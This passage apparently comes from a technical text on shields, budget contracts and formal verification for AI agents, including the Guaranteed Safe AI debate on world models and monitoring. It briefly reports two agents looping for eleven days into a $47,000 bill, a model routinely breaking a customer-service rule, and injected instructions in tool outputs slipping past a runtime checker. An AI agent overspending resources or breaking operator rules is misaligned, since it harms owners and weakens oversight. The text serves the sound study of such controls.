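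Unlike a monitor, a shield can change decisions. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) studies automated decisions about people from two groups, such as job applicants. The requirement might be that the two groups' acceptance rates differ by at most 10 percentage points after T decisions. For each person, the shield receives the group, the recommended decision and the penalty for changing it.

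The shield works backwards from the last decision. A complete history has a penalty of 0 if it is fair and an infinite penalty if it is not. At each earlier point, the shield compares the expected penalty of keeping the recommendation with that of changing it, and chooses the option with the lower one. It stores only four counters instead of the full history, recording how many people from each group have appeared and how many of them it has accepted, so the computation takes time polynomial in T instead of exponential. The expected penalties depend on a forecast of future applicants, but the fairness guarantee holds on every run even if the forecast is wrong.

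This is the finite horizon again, and repeating it month after month does not always work for differences between rates:

| | Group a accepted | Group b accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 90 of 100 | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Month 2 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 100 | 0 |
| Both months | 91 of 110 | 19 of 110 | about 65 points |

Shields for repeated periods need assumptions about how rarely members of each group appear in a period. A limit on a simple error rate needs no such assumptions, because if the rate is at most 1/4 in each month, it is at most 1/4 overall.

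*Energy Shields for Fairness* addresses both running and long-run averages. In one example, a platform shows advertisements from two companies with equal bids. Each company should get half of the views in the long run, and its share should stay between 0.4 and 0.6 after an initial burn-in period. A simple shield intervenes only when the share is about to leave this range. If a company has 40 of 100 views, the shield gives it the next one, since 40/101 would be below 0.4. But the shield does nothing to bring the share back to 1/2.

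An energy shield intervenes at random, with a probability that rises as the share x moves away from its target. With the energy function 4(x − 1/2)², it overrides an unfavourable choice 4% of the time when the share is 0.4 and 36% of the time when it is 0.2. Cano and colleagues bound the probability that the share leaves the tolerated range, and prove that it converges to the target under certain conditions. The formal guarantees weaken if the underlying decision-maker changes over time.

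### Cumulative limits for AI agents in practice

*Agent Contracts* begins with a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, running up a $47,000 bill. Ye and Tan propose contracts that give an agent a budget for each resource, such as tokens, calls to outside services or money. The agent must never use more of a resource than its budget allows, which in the notation used here is AG(Sum(cost) ≤ budget). When an agent delegates work, the budgets it hands out may not add up to more than its own.

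One experiment tested contracts on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. The contract limited the agents to 50,000 tokens and three rounds. Without it, they had six rounds and no token limit. Agents under contract used 90% fewer tokens. They solved 53% of the problems, compared with 60% for agents without a contract, but this difference was not statistically significant in a sample of this size.

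*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) describes a similar scheme with six limits, which the system checks before every round. The strictest setting allows 5 rounds, 15 calls, 10,000 tokens, 30 seconds, one retry and no handoffs to other agents.

ContrAgent is the closest of these systems to the logics with totals. Its contracts are LTL formulas over finite histories that can compare the number of calls to a tool, or the tokens used so far, with a constant. In their most general form, such contracts resemble LTL with running totals. Xiao and colleagues avoid undecidability by keeping the counters outside the automaton and evaluating each comparison at the current step, so the automaton receives only "true" or "false".

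They also check whether the contracts in a library conflict. They treat comparisons as labels and add the arithmetic relations between them, for example that a count of at most 5 cannot be above 7. This keeps the check finite, but these relations do not describe how a counter changes between steps. For example, a requirement that a count be 3 now and 1 later is impossible because counts never fall, but no single step contains a contradiction.

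On a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven domains, ContrAgent raised the agent's refusal rate for forbidden requests from 32% to 98%. The agent's completion rate for permitted tasks fell from 91% to 90%.

Most cumulative limits in these systems are fixed caps on counters that only go up. Such a cap can be tracked with a counter that stops at its maximum, so it would be easy to verify in advance whether a finite model stays within the cap. The systems check the caps only at run time because there is no trustworthy finite model of the agent, not because the problem is undecidable.

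### The model behind a proof

A proof about the purchasing agent covers only a graph with three states and five moves. In that graph, the error rate never exceeds 1/3, because an idle step and a purchase come before each refund. If the real merchant sometimes splits a refund into two payments, the graph needs another move, from refund to itself. The sequence idle, buy, refund, refund then has an error rate of 1/2, so the 1/3 limit proved for the original graph is false for the real system.

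Extra moves in the model are less dangerous. If a model includes everything the agent can do and some things it cannot, any requirement that holds on all runs of the model also holds for the agent. The checker may raise false alarms, though, by reporting violations on runs the agent cannot produce. A result that "some run" of the model meets a requirement may not hold for the agent, because the run the checker finds may also be one the agent cannot produce.

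*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes basing AI safety on proofs of this general kind. In this approach, a world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the purchasing agent, these three parts would be the weighted structure, the formula and the model checker. The result can be a bound on the probability of harm instead of a strict proof. The world model need not be complete, but it should include all future effects that matter to the specification and overestimate them where possible.

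Critics doubt that such models are feasible. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* identifies Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* as the most substantive criticisms. One objection was that supporters expect proofs of a 0% failure rate for complex AI software in the physical world. Agustin Martinez Suñé replied that this misdescribes the proposal, because the specification can allow some probability of harm.

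That reply does not answer the more basic objection, because a probability bound depends on the world model as much as a strict proof does. In the discussion below the response, one critic called it "risible" to claim that anyone could find overestimates that are both correct and informative. A model in which the agent might do anything is correct but cannot be used to prove anything useful. The critic also called monitoring an excellent idea, but argued that a real guarantee would make it pointless.

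For totals, the first objection is weaker than it is for AI systems in general. If every payment has to pass through a gate that admits only the moves in the graph, then the graph correctly models the agent's payments, however the language model behind it works. The owner can then get an informative bound on spending, provided the gate and the payment records can be trusted. Nothing comparable exists for the effects of what the agent writes to people. Xiao and colleagues encountered this limit when they tested ContrAgent against instructions planted in tool outputs. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no harmful tool call, so a check on tool calls had nothing to detect.

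The specification can be wrong too. On another customer-service benchmark, the model Claude 3.7 completed 25–60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it completed no task four times without breaking a rule. Most of the runs that broke a rule broke the one against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, as did nearly all of the model's otherwise successful runs. ContrAgent's verdict is accurate, but the owner can't tell from it whether any customer was worse off.

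A guarantee holds only as long as the model is right, which the critic's point about monitoring overlooks. A monitor can add up the agent's spending and also check its actual moves against the graph. If it recorded two refunds in a row, the owner would know that the graph is missing a move and that the limit of 1/3 needs a new proof.
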